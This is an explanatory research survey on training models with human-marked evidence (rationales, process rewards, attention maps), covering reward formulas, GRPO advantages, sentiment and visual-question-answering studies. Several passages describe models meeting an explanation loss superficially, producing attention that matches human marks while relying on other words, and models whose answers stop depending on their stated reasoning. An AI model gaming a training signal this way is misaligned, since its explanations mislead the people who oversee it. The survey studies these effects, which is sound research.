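# Training AI models to use the evidence humans marked when other valid evidence exists

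## How human-marked evidence becomes a training signal

A training set for a machine-learning model usually pairs each input with a correct answer, such as a film review with "positive" or a word problem with 14. Some training sets also include marked evidence, which is the part of the input or the steps of working that a person selected to justify the answer. In text, this evidence is usually highlighted words or sentences, and researchers call it a rationale. It can also be a region of an image, a passage in a long document or a line of a worked solution. Researchers began training text classifiers on rationales in the 2000s, and by 2026 they were using such marks, some human and some machine-made, in the reinforcement learning of large language models.

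The evidence humans mark is an attractive training signal because it carries more information than an answer does. But many questions have more than one good justification, and annotators often stop after finding one.

### Two passages, one mark

Suppose an annotator is asked whether the harbour bridge in an imaginary town was open by 1935. The document contains two passages, either of which answers the question. Passage A, in a chronology, gives March 1932 as the date the bridge opened to traffic. Passage B, in a later chapter on transport, mentions that trams were crossing the bridge every ten minutes in 1934. The annotator reads from the top, highlights passage A and stops, so passage B goes unmarked.

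A model that answers "yes" from passage B has taken an alternative route, which is a valid way to reach the right answer without using the marked evidence. In mathematics the equivalent is a valid solution that does not follow the reference solution.

The highlight supports the claim that passage A is enough, but not that it is the only passage that would be. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) treats these as separate conditions. Sufficiency holds if the selected text predicts the answer as well as the whole input does. Comprehensiveness holds if the remaining text leaves more uncertainty about the answer than the selected text does, by at least a fixed margin. Passage A is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the remaining text still contains passage B.

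DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) wrote in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, that rationales should by definition be sufficient for a prediction but may not be comprehensive. For three of the datasets, they added exhaustive marks on some or all of the test examples. These help with grading a model but don't fix the incomplete marks it learns from.

Even sufficiency depends on who or what is making the prediction. A small classifier may not have learned that trams cannot cross an unopened bridge, which a person would know. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that the two standard measures depend on the underlying model, and warns that a rationale resembling a human one may not score high on either.

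### Why anyone supervises the process

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to ignore the marks and use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with an outcome reward and an equally weighted reward for formatting, without constraining the content of the reasoning.

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the model read passage A, passage B or neither. A model that read neither may have guessed, or it may have picked up a spurious correlation. This is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it, such as "questions about bridges usually have the answer yes". *ContextRL* (2026) gives a real example from a physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model described one pair as attracting when the picture showed like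 poles facing each other, but it still chose the correct option, so training on the outcome alone would have reinforced the mistake.

Process supervision gives feedback on the intermediate steps as well as, or instead of, the final answer, which can be right even when a step is wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made an early comparison between a model trained on whether its final answers were right and one trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their error rates on final answers were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions that reached the right answer, human raters found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. These last two figures are rough because the raters often disagreed.

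A more recent study, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers trained a small language model on 40 puzzle-like tasks with an outcome reward. They cut the reasoning short at successive points and measured how far the model's answer shifted. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. Where the reasoning ended up mattering little, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. The finding is limited to models of a few billion parameters, and on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably came to matter more.

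Yu and colleagues also fixed much of the problem by adding their own measures to the reward, without using human solutions. So a good reason to supervise the process is not necessarily a reason to supervise it with human marks.

### Four ways for a mark to enter training

The oldest of the four in common use is the explanation loss. It relies on an attribution method, a procedure that scores how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output, and it penalises the difference between those scores and the human marks. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the quantity to be minimised as

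classification loss + λ × explanation loss

where λ sets how heavily the marks count. When they apply it to a model's attention weights, the target divides a total weight of one evenly among the highlighted words and assigns zero to every other word. A model that attends only to passage B can therefore have a perfect classification loss and the worst possible explanation loss. The alternative route cannot get full credit, however good it is, and λ is the price of taking it.

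An overlap reward works on choices instead of attribution scores: the model names the evidence it is using, or writes its next step, and earns more the closer this comes to the marked version. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, have a model list the passages it needs from a long document before answering. (A language model marked the correct passages in their data, but human marks would enter the formula in the same way.) They score the list by precision P, the share of chosen passages that are marked, and recall R, the share of marked passages that the model chose:

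F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 2, as in the paper's experiments, missing a marked passage lowers F more than adding a superfluous one. The model receives 1 + F for a correct answer and a tenth of F for a wrong one. In the bridge example, a correct answer earns 2 if the model chooses A, about 1.83 if it chooses both passages, and 1 if it chooses B alone, because F is then zero. Choosing B therefore earns half the reward of choosing A, although B is equally valid evidence. The paper acknowledges that a model may sometimes answer correctly from "alternative supporting evidence".

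The same idea applies to worked solutions. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for how closely the text of its next step matches an expert's. In the paper's mathematics experiments, the expert is a stronger AI model. The score is twice the length of the matching text divided by the combined length of the two steps. A valid step that starts a different solution gets a low score because it shares little text with the expert's step. The model's private reasoning before each step is not scored, so the model has some freedom there.

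With correctness labels, annotators judge steps the model has already written. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to label each step positive, negative or neutral, while Uesato and colleagues asked for the first step containing a major mistake. A solution that uses other valid evidence can in principle get full credit. "Trams crossed the bridge in 1934, so it was open by 1935" contains no error, so the annotator has no reason to object that passage A would have been more direct.

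A preference for familiar routes can still enter the training signal, though. Uesato's annotators could see a reference solution while judging, and Lightman's could give a negative label to a step that was merely "unreasonable". Because people cannot label every solution a model writes, developers train a process reward model (PRM) on the labels to score new steps, and any such preference that the PRM learns will affect its scores. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes many pipelines that replace some or all of the human labelling with automatic checks. The scoring rule can also favour shorter solutions. Lightman and colleagues rank a solution by multiplying together the PRM's probabilities that each step is correct, so at 0.95 per step, a four-step solution scores 0.81 and an equally sound twelve-step solution scores 0.54.

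The newest arrangement gives a judge model a record of how a person did the task. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions about large photographs by zooming in on parts of them. An annotator had already searched the same photographs, and software condensed the annotator's mouse movements and zooms into a short written record. The judge, a vision-language model with fixed weights, receives that record together with the agent's search. It grades the search on five criteria, including whether the views obtained support the answer. The reward is the weighted grade if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

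The judge is meant to use the record as a guide to what the question requires, without demanding the annotator's exact actions. The formula allows a different search to get full marks, but whether it does depends on how the judge model scores an agent that returns passage B when the record points to passage A.

### Attempts graded against each other

So far an alternative route that earns less still earns something. In much recent reinforcement learning that is no comfort, because the training algorithm ignores the absolute size of a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, known as group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, each attempt receives a reward r, and the algorithm computes

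A = (r − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the attempts at that question and s is their standard deviation. A is the group-relative advantage. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version every word of an attempt shares one advantage; the process version rewards each step, and gives each word the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it.

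The table works this through for four imagined attempts at the bridge question, using the LongRLVR reward.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | With overlap reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A, correct | 1 | +0.58 | 2.00 | +1.01 |
| Chooses A and B, correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1.83 | +0.79 |
| Chooses B, correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1.00 | −0.31 |
| Chooses A, wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

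The third attempt contains no mistakes. Training makes it more likely under the outcome reward but less likely under the overlap reward, even though its overlap reward is still well above that of the wrong answer.

If every attempt in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Deng and colleagues point to this as a weakness of outcome rewards on very easy or very hard questions, and it is one reason to want a graded signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions where nearly all the attempts are right or nearly all are wrong.

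This side effect can penalize correct attempts that use other evidence. Suppose eight attempts are all correct, seven using passage A and one using passage B. With only an outcome reward, all eight advantages are zero. Adding an overlap bonus for passage A gives the B attempt an advantage of about −2.65. Making the bonus a hundred times smaller changes almost nothing, because each reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. A judge that grades unfamiliar searches slightly lower would have the same effect in an all-correct group.

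### Three charges, and what would settle them

The most direct criticism to follow from this arithmetic is that training on marks penalises valid alternatives. A fall in the share of answers that come from passage B is weak evidence of harm, because a model might reasonably prefer passage A when both are present. A better test is to delete passage A, leave passage B, and compare a model trained on the marks with an otherwise identical model trained on answers alone. If the model trained on the marks does worse, the penalty has harmed its ability to use passage B, but if the two do equally well, that ability is intact.

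Another complaint is that marks pass on human blind spots. Suppose no annotator, over thousands of documents, noticed that tram services help to date a bridge. Telling annotators to mark everything relevant would not help, since none of them saw the evidence. *DeepSeek-R1* argues more broadly that copying human reasoning caps a model's performance and keeps it from finding better, non-human ways to reason. Its outcome-trained model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition without human solutions to imitate during that training. This shows how far a model can get without such solutions, but showing that they would have held it back would take a matched model trained with them. (The outcome-trained model also wrote poorly readable text that mixed languages, and DeepSeek added thousands of examples in a more human style when training the final version.) Testing the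 complaint about marks requires a sign that predicts the answer, that annotators missed and that someone later verified. The complaint holds if mark-trained models do worse than answer-trained ones on cases that depend on that sign.

A remaining objection is that the model may only appear to rely on the marked evidence. An explanation loss acts on attribution scores, and a model can change its scores without changing what it relies on. Similarly, a model trained with an overlap reward can list passage A and then answer from B or from memory. Ferreira and colleagues check for this by applying attribution methods that were not used in training. If the scores from these methods also move towards the human marks, the model's reliance has probably changed. If only the trained scores move, the model has just learned to produce the expected scores. Another check removes the marked evidence and measures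 how far the model's confidence drops. In the bridge example, this could be misleading, because a model that had used passage A could fall back on B once A was gone, and its confidence would hardly move. A clearer test is to remove B, alter A so that it dates the opening to 1938, and see whether the model gives that date.

An additional loss can help regardless of what the annotators marked, by discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely, and an additional reward can help simply by separating attempts that would otherwise tie. All of these tests rest on the assumption that the gain comes from the content of the marks. A wrong-marks control checks this by repeating the training with random, irrelevant or mismatched marks in place of the human ones. If the gain survives, the content of the human marks did not cause it. In HaPRL, Chen and colleagues gave the judge a record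 that belonged to a different question, and the agent's average accuracy fell from 44.26% to 28.63%, below the 33.98% that it reached with an outcome reward alone.

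## Sentiment classifiers trained on highlighted words

Film reviewers usually make their verdict clear more than once. A reviewer might call the script lazy, complain about the ending and admit to checking the time, and any one of these remarks shows that the review is negative. The bridge document in the earlier example had one spare piece of evidence, but a review can easily have ten. Researchers developed much of rationale training on this kind of text, so if the training makes models worse at using other valid evidence, the harm should show up here.

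### Early work on what to notice and what to ignore

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, started from 2,000 movie reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the researchers read 1,800 of these and highlighted the phrases that justified each verdict, between eight and nine per review on average. The highlighting was incomplete by design, as the written instructions to annotators included the sentence "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything".

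Their classifier was a support vector machine, which in this version gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. For every highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and they required the classifier to score the original more confidently than the copy. For a positive review the requirement is

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

where w is the list of word weights, x is the original, v is the copy and μ is the required margin. (Training may break the rule at a cost.) The left-hand side is just the combined weight of whatever the deletion removed. The rule makes highlighted phrases count for something, but it doesn't charge the classifier for using the rest of the review. A complaint that nobody highlighted can keep all of its weight.

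With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 held-back reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%. Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on cut-down reviews. Removing the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy, and keeping only those phrases lowered it further. The annotator had found a lot of the evidence, but the classifier also learned from text the annotator had not highlighted.

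*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports, "rather unexpectedly", that rationales produced by software helped as much as human ones, so the gain may not have required human annotators. This is weaker evidence than a control using wrong marks would give, since the software may well have picked many of the same words as the humans.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, approached the problem from the other side and marked what a model should ignore. Their method uses the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. They added to the usual loss

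λ × (the sum of squared gradients over every input marked irrelevant)

They had considered training the model to have large gradients on the relevant inputs instead, but decided against it because a confident model should often have small gradients everywhere, and because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

One test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network did as well as it had on digits without squares.

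Another of their experiments is closer to the case of two good passages. They made tiny colour images that a model could classify by checking either whether the four corner pixels matched or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Both rules always gave the right answer. Without the penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top-row rule. The penalty made the model abandon a valid rule, and ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed this change, because every test image satisfied both rules or neither.

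The same images show why the penalty is attractive. When the researchers penalised the network for using anything except the corners, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. If the marks identify a rule that always works, the model doesn't need the rest of the input, which can slow its learning.

Ross and colleagues also used the penalty to find other evidence a network could use. They trained a network, marked as irrelevant whatever it had relied on, and trained another. On the digits with grey squares, one round restored normal accuracy without any human marks.

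Later work on text often penalised models for using unhighlighted words, as if annotators had marked each of those words as irrelevant, the way someone might mark a grey square. But an annotator who highlights "lazy script" and moves on hasn't judged the complaint in the next paragraph.

The ERASER benchmark put Zaidan's reviews and six other datasets into a common format, which made this kind of training much easier to try. DeYoung and colleagues also distinguished plausible explanations, which agree with what people would mark, from faithful ones, which identify what the model relied on. They warned that agreement with human marks doesn't show that the model relied on the marked words, and cited work showing how easily training can produce deceptive attention weights.

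### Closer matching, little extra accuracy

By 2021 researchers had tried rationales in many kinds of model, mostly without a significant gain in accuracy. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) looked for the reason by testing BERT, a small and widely used language model from 2018, on true-or-false questions about short texts. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, BERT scored 68% when it saw the whole document and 74% when it saw only the sentences people had marked. So the marks could help BERT if it could learn to find those sentences itself.

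The usual way to teach a model to use the evidence humans marked is to train one network to select words and a second to answer from them. When the selector was trained without human marks, the overlap between its selections and the human-marked words scored 22.2 out of 100. Training it on the marks raised the overlap to 46.5, but accuracy barely changed, from 67.2% to 67.0%. Plain BERT, which has no selector, reached 68.1%.

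Part of the explanation is that leaving out words humans marked hurts a classifier much more than including words they didn't mark. Carton and colleagues randomly altered the human marks on MultiRC. Dropping about 40% of the marked words eliminated the advantage over using the full text, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A training signal that penalizes both mistakes equally therefore pushes the selector to choose too few words.

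The marks also varied in quality. For 26% of the MultiRC rationales, BERT gave the wrong answer from the marked text alone. With the whole document, it got 27% of those questions right, or about 7% of the whole set. The unmarked text may have supplied other valid evidence in some of these cases and context that the annotator took for granted in others. Some of the right answers will also have been luck, since the questions were true-or-false.

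The researchers' best version scored 71.2% on MultiRC, three points above plain BERT. It penalized missing a marked word more heavily and selected whole sentences. It found 78.4% of the marked words, up from 52.9%, while the share of its selections that people had marked rose only from 41.5% to 44.9%. It also stopped hiding the unselected words from the second network and instead tagged the selected ones as important. A model built this way can still answer from passage B. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that the tags no longer guarantee much about what the answer depends on.

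The gains elsewhere were smaller, at 1.3 points on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and a statistically insignificant 0.4 points on e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The MultiRC and FEVER figures each come from the best of 72 configurations, so they may be slightly too high. When the researchers skipped the marks that didn't let BERT answer correctly, accuracy stayed the same or fell, possibly because the selector had less to learn from.

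Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, returned to that idea with a wider set of experiments. They trained four small models on 14 tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and argument detection, with and without a loss that pulls attention in the last layer towards the words humans marked. They expected the marks to help most where a model could predict the answer from the marked words alone.

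That did not happen, and on individual examples the models sometimes did better when the surrounding text mattered a great deal. The attention loss raised average performance in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about what chance would produce. Only ten of those improvements looked consistent across repeated runs, five of them with BERT, and even that count is rough because each combination was run only three times. The attention loss had one clear success, improving BERT's score by 14% when it had to recognise arguments on topics absent from its training data.

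Any gain from highlighting also has to justify the annotators' time. Zaidan and colleagues found that highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of their four annotators, but suggested that it could sometimes be a better use of time than labelling more reviews. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared adding highlights with adding labelled reports when training models to classify cancer pathology reports. Adding 96,679 expert highlights as training examples raised their basic model's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of labelled reports raised it to 90.3%. The comparison favours the reports, which averaged nearly 600 words against 14 for a highlight, and it does not hold annotation time equal. In preliminary tests, using the highlights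 to guide attention did worse than adding them as training examples.

### Good scores from an unchanged model

The work above concerns whether the answers improve, but Ferreira and colleagues asked whether training with an explanation loss makes a classifier rely on the marked words. Their joint loss, L_cls + λL_expl, adds a weighted explanation loss to the classification loss.

Ferreira and colleagues trained on SST-2, a collection of single sentences from movie reviews with positive or negative labels. The rationales came from a rule that converted people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases into marks on words, rather than from people highlighting words directly. Kamp and colleagues used a version built by the same procedure, in which the marks cover 46% of each sentence on average. Ferreira and colleagues tested the models on held-back SST-2 sentences and on longer reviews from other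 sources, including Zaidan's movie reviews and Yelp's reviews of businesses. They trained each setup 15 times from different random starting points.

The simplest version trains the attention weights in the model's top layer to match the marks. To see whether anything else had changed, the researchers scored the trained models with attribution methods not used in training. The two most important are ALTI and DecompX. ALTI tracks how information from each word mixes into the others, layer by layer. DecompX does something similar but covers more of the network's components, and one version also follows each word's contribution through the classification head, the last step that turns the model's internal state into a prediction.

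AUC measures how well the scores agree with the human marks. It is the percent chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 50. The last two columns of the table are for a stricter kind of training, described below.

| Attribution method | No marks | Trained on top-layer attention | Strict, attention rollout | Strict, input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
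| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 | 42.9 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 81.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 | 64.8 |
| DecompX with classification head | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 | 61.3 |

Before training on the marks, the model's top layer tended to give marked words less attention than unmarked ones. After training, its agreement with people was good, at 78.6, but four of the other five measures barely changed. A researcher who looked only at the attention weights would have concluded that the model now processed reviews the way people do.

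The exception is ALTI, which rose from 59.0 to 64.5, about twice the usual variation between runs. This could reflect a small shift in reliance, but it is weak evidence because ALTI evidently responds to changes in attention even when there is no classification to explain. Ferreira and colleagues also trained a model on the explanation loss alone, without teaching it to classify, and that model scored 78.2 under ALTI and 52.0 under DecompX with the head.

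A transformer's attention can shift to the marked words while its verdict still depends on other words. At each layer, every word's internal representation takes in information from other words, so by the top layer the representation at one word's position can contain information from the whole sentence. Suppose a review reads "I kept checking my watch through this dull film", and only "dull" is marked. The lower layers can copy information from "checking my watch" into the position of "dull". If the top layer then puts all its attention on "dull", the explanation loss is zero, although the verdict may still depend on "checking my watch".

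The classifier can get around this training in an even simpler way. It reads its verdict from a special marker at the start of the text, and the lower layers can write information directly to that marker. A bypass built into every layer then carries the information past the top layer's attention. Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement layer by layer and found that the training had changed only the top layer.

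This complicates the claim that such training penalises models for using unmarked evidence. In principle, a model that uses such evidence incurs the full explanation loss. In practice, it can avoid most of that loss by adjusting one layer, which makes the explanation misleading while the model continues to use the unmarked evidence as before.

### What happened when the model had to comply

Some attribution methods are harder to satisfy this way. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers, so an unmarked word that enters in an early layer still affects the final score. Input × gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, also depends on the whole network. When Ferreira and colleagues used either method in the ordinary joint loss, the model hardly changed. With rollout, agreement rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, and the explanation loss stayed at about twice the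 lowest value they knew was achievable because training favored classification over reducing that loss.

They therefore changed the problem to

minimise L_cls subject to L_expl ≤ b

with b set close to that lowest value. The model could no longer trade a bad explanation score for a good classification score. Top-layer attention could still satisfy the limit superficially: its own agreement reached 87.6 and DecompX with the head stayed at 57.6. With the other two methods the results were different, as the right-hand columns above show. Under strict training with rollout, every measure moved towards the human marks, including DecompX, which had no role in the training. The model really did rely more on the marked words.

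It also became a worse classifier. The next table gives F1, a measure of accuracy that weights positive and negative reviews equally, with the standard deviation across the 15 runs.

| Test set | No marks | Trained on top-layer attention | Strict, attention rollout | Strict, input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 91.6 ± 1.5 |
| Movies | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 75.8 ± 15.1 |
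| Yelp | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.0 ± 6.2 |
| IMDB | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 83.4 ± 7.6 |
| Amazon | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 84.1 ± 0.6 | 81.4 ± 0.8 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

The fall from 91.0 to 75.8 on Movies is the least trustworthy result in the table. The runs differed by 15 points, and training this version was so unstable that only about one model in three learned both tasks, so the researchers had to train extra models to get 15 that did. The results for Rollout are clearer. It lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.5 points on every test set, with little variation between runs except on Movies.

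These results suggest, but don't prove, that training on the marks led the classifiers to neglect good evidence. If the unmarked words had mostly offered spurious correlations peculiar to SST-2, relying on them less should have helped on Yelp and Amazon, but it hurt. The result also fits Zaidan's finding that classifiers learned something useful from the text around the highlights.

Another possible explanation is that the explanation loss requires more than reliance on the right words. For rollout, its target gives every marked word exactly the same share and every other word nothing, so a "the" that happened to fall inside a marked phrase counts as much as "superb". A model could be using all the right evidence and still have to distort its computation to match that target. Deleting the marked words, as in the passage A test, could separate the two explanations, but Ferreira and colleagues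 did not try it.

### The case for training on highlights anyway

The ordinary joint loss helped slightly on unfamiliar reviews. Models trained on top-layer attention had a higher average F1 than the unguided ones on all four outside test sets, with the largest gain, 2.1 points, on Movies. Much of the improvement came from having fewer bad runs. The best unguided models were about as good, but more of the unguided runs did poorly on new kinds of review, so the joint loss is useful to anyone who can train only one model.

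Greater reliance on the marked words does not seem to explain the improvement. The guided models did better with little sign of such reliance, while the strictly trained models did worse despite clear signs of it. Across individual runs, Ferreira and colleagues found no correlation between agreement with the marks and F1 on new reviews. The extra loss may help by discouraging overfitting. Ross and colleagues note that their penalty can improve performance on new data even when it covers every input, in which case the marks contain no information. Training the sentiment models on random marks would help settle this. Researchers have run that control on models that answer questions about images, but Ferreira and colleagues did not run it.

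Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) got more encouraging results with a different design in *REFER*. They trained a word selector and a classifier together, so that the selector also learned from the classifier's errors. They report better accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness than earlier methods, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The classifier learns to answer from the selected words, which makes superficial compliance harder.

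One part of their loss, however, could discourage the use of other valid evidence more strongly than anything in Zaidan's method. It rewards the classifier for becoming less confident when the selected words are removed. In the bridge example, if the selector picks passage A, training pushes the classifier to be unsure when only passage B is left, even though B answers the question. Zaidan's rule looks similar, but it applies to a total score that can keep growing, so A and B can both add to it. A probability cannot rise above one, so if B alone makes the classifier almost certain, removing A changes very little. The classifier can then satisfy this part of the loss only by relying less on B, unless the selector learns to pick B as well. The usual measure of faithfulness, which Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also use, rewards the same drop in confidence, so a classifier that had lost the ability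 to use B would score better on it.

People seem to prefer the explanations from classifiers trained with rationales. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained two versions of a classifier on Zaidan's reviews, one with the highlights and one without. Each version picked out the three sentences to which it gave the most weight. For 166 reviews that both versions had classified correctly, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged which version's sentences better supported the verdict. They preferred the rationale-trained version for 43.47% of the reviews and the other for 20.48%, and judged the rest equal. The version trained without highlights tended to pick sentences about the plot.

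These judgements measure plausibility, since the workers could not know what the model relied on. But the explanations probably reflect what the model used more accurately than attention in a transformer would. The classifier encoded each sentence separately and then took a weighted sum of the encodings. No encoding contained information from another sentence, so a sentence with almost no weight had little chance to influence the prediction. How far a model can satisfy an explanation loss without relying on the marked evidence therefore depends a good deal on its architecture.

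Strout and colleagues also noticed that, on reviews both versions got wrong, the rationale-trained one tended to pick sentences supporting its mistaken prediction, while the other more often picked sentences that pointed to the right answer. The reported accuracies imply there were only nine such reviews, and the researchers call the analysis too small to be conclusive. If the pattern is real, the training makes errors harder for a reader to catch.

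Researchers continue to train attention on highlights, especially for hate speech, where a platform may have to justify removing a post. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) penalises the squared difference between a model's attention and the human marks, and describes the resulting explanations as plausible and faithful. *X-MuTeST* (2026) first trains attention on human marks, then switches to targets generated by its own explanation method. Given Ferreira's results, attention that matches the marks is not enough to support a claim that the explanations are faithful.

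It is uncertain how far those results extend, because they come from one small pretrained model and one kind of task. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently. That seems right for the superficial compliance, which requires only a transformer with several layers and a loss computed on the last one. The drop in accuracy may be more specific to sentiment. Carton and colleagues point out that sentiment is often scattered through a text, whereas a MultiRC question depends on two to four specific sentences. Where annotators have marked everything that bears on the answer, forcing a model to rely on the marks should reduce its accuracy less.

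## Visual question answering trained on human attention maps

Visual question answering is the task of answering written questions about images. Human-marked evidence seems better suited to this task than to film reviews, because the marks are more likely to be complete. A review can support its verdict in ten places, but the answer to "What colour is the dog?" usually depends on one part of a photograph. Researchers also had an obvious fault to correct in the models of the 2010s, which often found the right answer without making much use of the image.

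### Answers learned from the wording

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) described models that answered "2" to most questions starting "how many" and "white" to questions about colour. These habits raise accuracy because some answers are much more common than others. On VQA v2, a standard dataset, a model given only the question scored 43%, while a widely used model also given the picture scored 52%.

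An ordinary test can't expose the habit, because the same answers are common in training and in the test. Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data to make a new benchmark, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"). They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, so that "What color is the" with the answer "white" formed one group and the same opening with "black" formed another. They put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" is tennis in training and skiing in the test. The two models above fell to about 16% and 25% accuracy.

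With this design, the answer frequencies a model learns in training mislead it at test time. If the training questions with a given opening have the answer "no", the test questions with that opening have the answer "yes". A model can therefore score higher on VQA-CP just by relying less on those frequencies, even if it uses the image no better.

### HINT and SCR

Two methods from 2019 were meant to fix the problem by using human marks. Both started from UpDn, a model that uses features of objects detected in the picture. The marks came from an earlier project in which people saw a question with a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of the photograph until they could answer. Each of these attention maps therefore records the parts that were enough for one person to answer the question.

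Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, had human attention maps for about 6% of the questions. They gave each detected region two scores. The human score is high if the person focused more on that region than on the rest of the picture. The model's score is an input gradient, as in Ross and colleagues' method, taken for the correct answer. When the two scores rank a pair of regions in opposite orders, the explanation loss adds the gap between the model's scores for that pair.

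Suppose a photograph shows two bunches of bananas and the annotator sharpened only the left one. If the model's answer to "What colour are the bananas?" depends more on the right bunch, training penalizes the model, even though either bunch is enough to answer the question.

HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights gave an accuracy of 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that later layers can ignore the regions given high attention weights, much as happened in the sentiment classifiers. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 with the gradients.

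Wu and Mooney (2019) proposed SCR, a method that is less strict about the marks, in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*. SCR starts from a set of six objects that should include the important one. The first penalty applies unless some object in the set influences the correct answer at least as much as every object outside it does. A right-hand bunch of bananas that mattered equally would not trigger this penalty.

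The second penalty addresses a different mistake. UpDn answered "hot dog" when asked what a man was eating, even though it relied on the region containing a banana. SCR takes the marked object that most influences the correct answer and reduces that object's influence on any wrong answers the model ranks above the correct one.

SCR reached 49.1% with the human attention maps and 49.5% with objects taken from people's written explanations. It reached 48.5% with objects named in the question or answer, which required no extra human marking.

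### Training on the wrong regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the wrong-marks control on both methods. In one version they replaced each region's human score with one minus that score, so training favoured the least relevant regions. In another they used random scores. The table gives averages over five runs. SCR's human marks here come from the written explanations.

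| Training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test questions | VQA v2, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no marks | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human marks | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human marks | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random regions | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
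| Penalty without regions | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

On the VQA-CP test, training on the wrong regions worked as well as training on the right ones. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data made no difference either. The versions of each method did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but all of them clearly beat the baseline.

The penalty in the last row pushes the model's score for every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero on a fixed 1% of the training questions. It doesn't use the picture's regions, yet it matched methods that needed tens of thousands of human marks.

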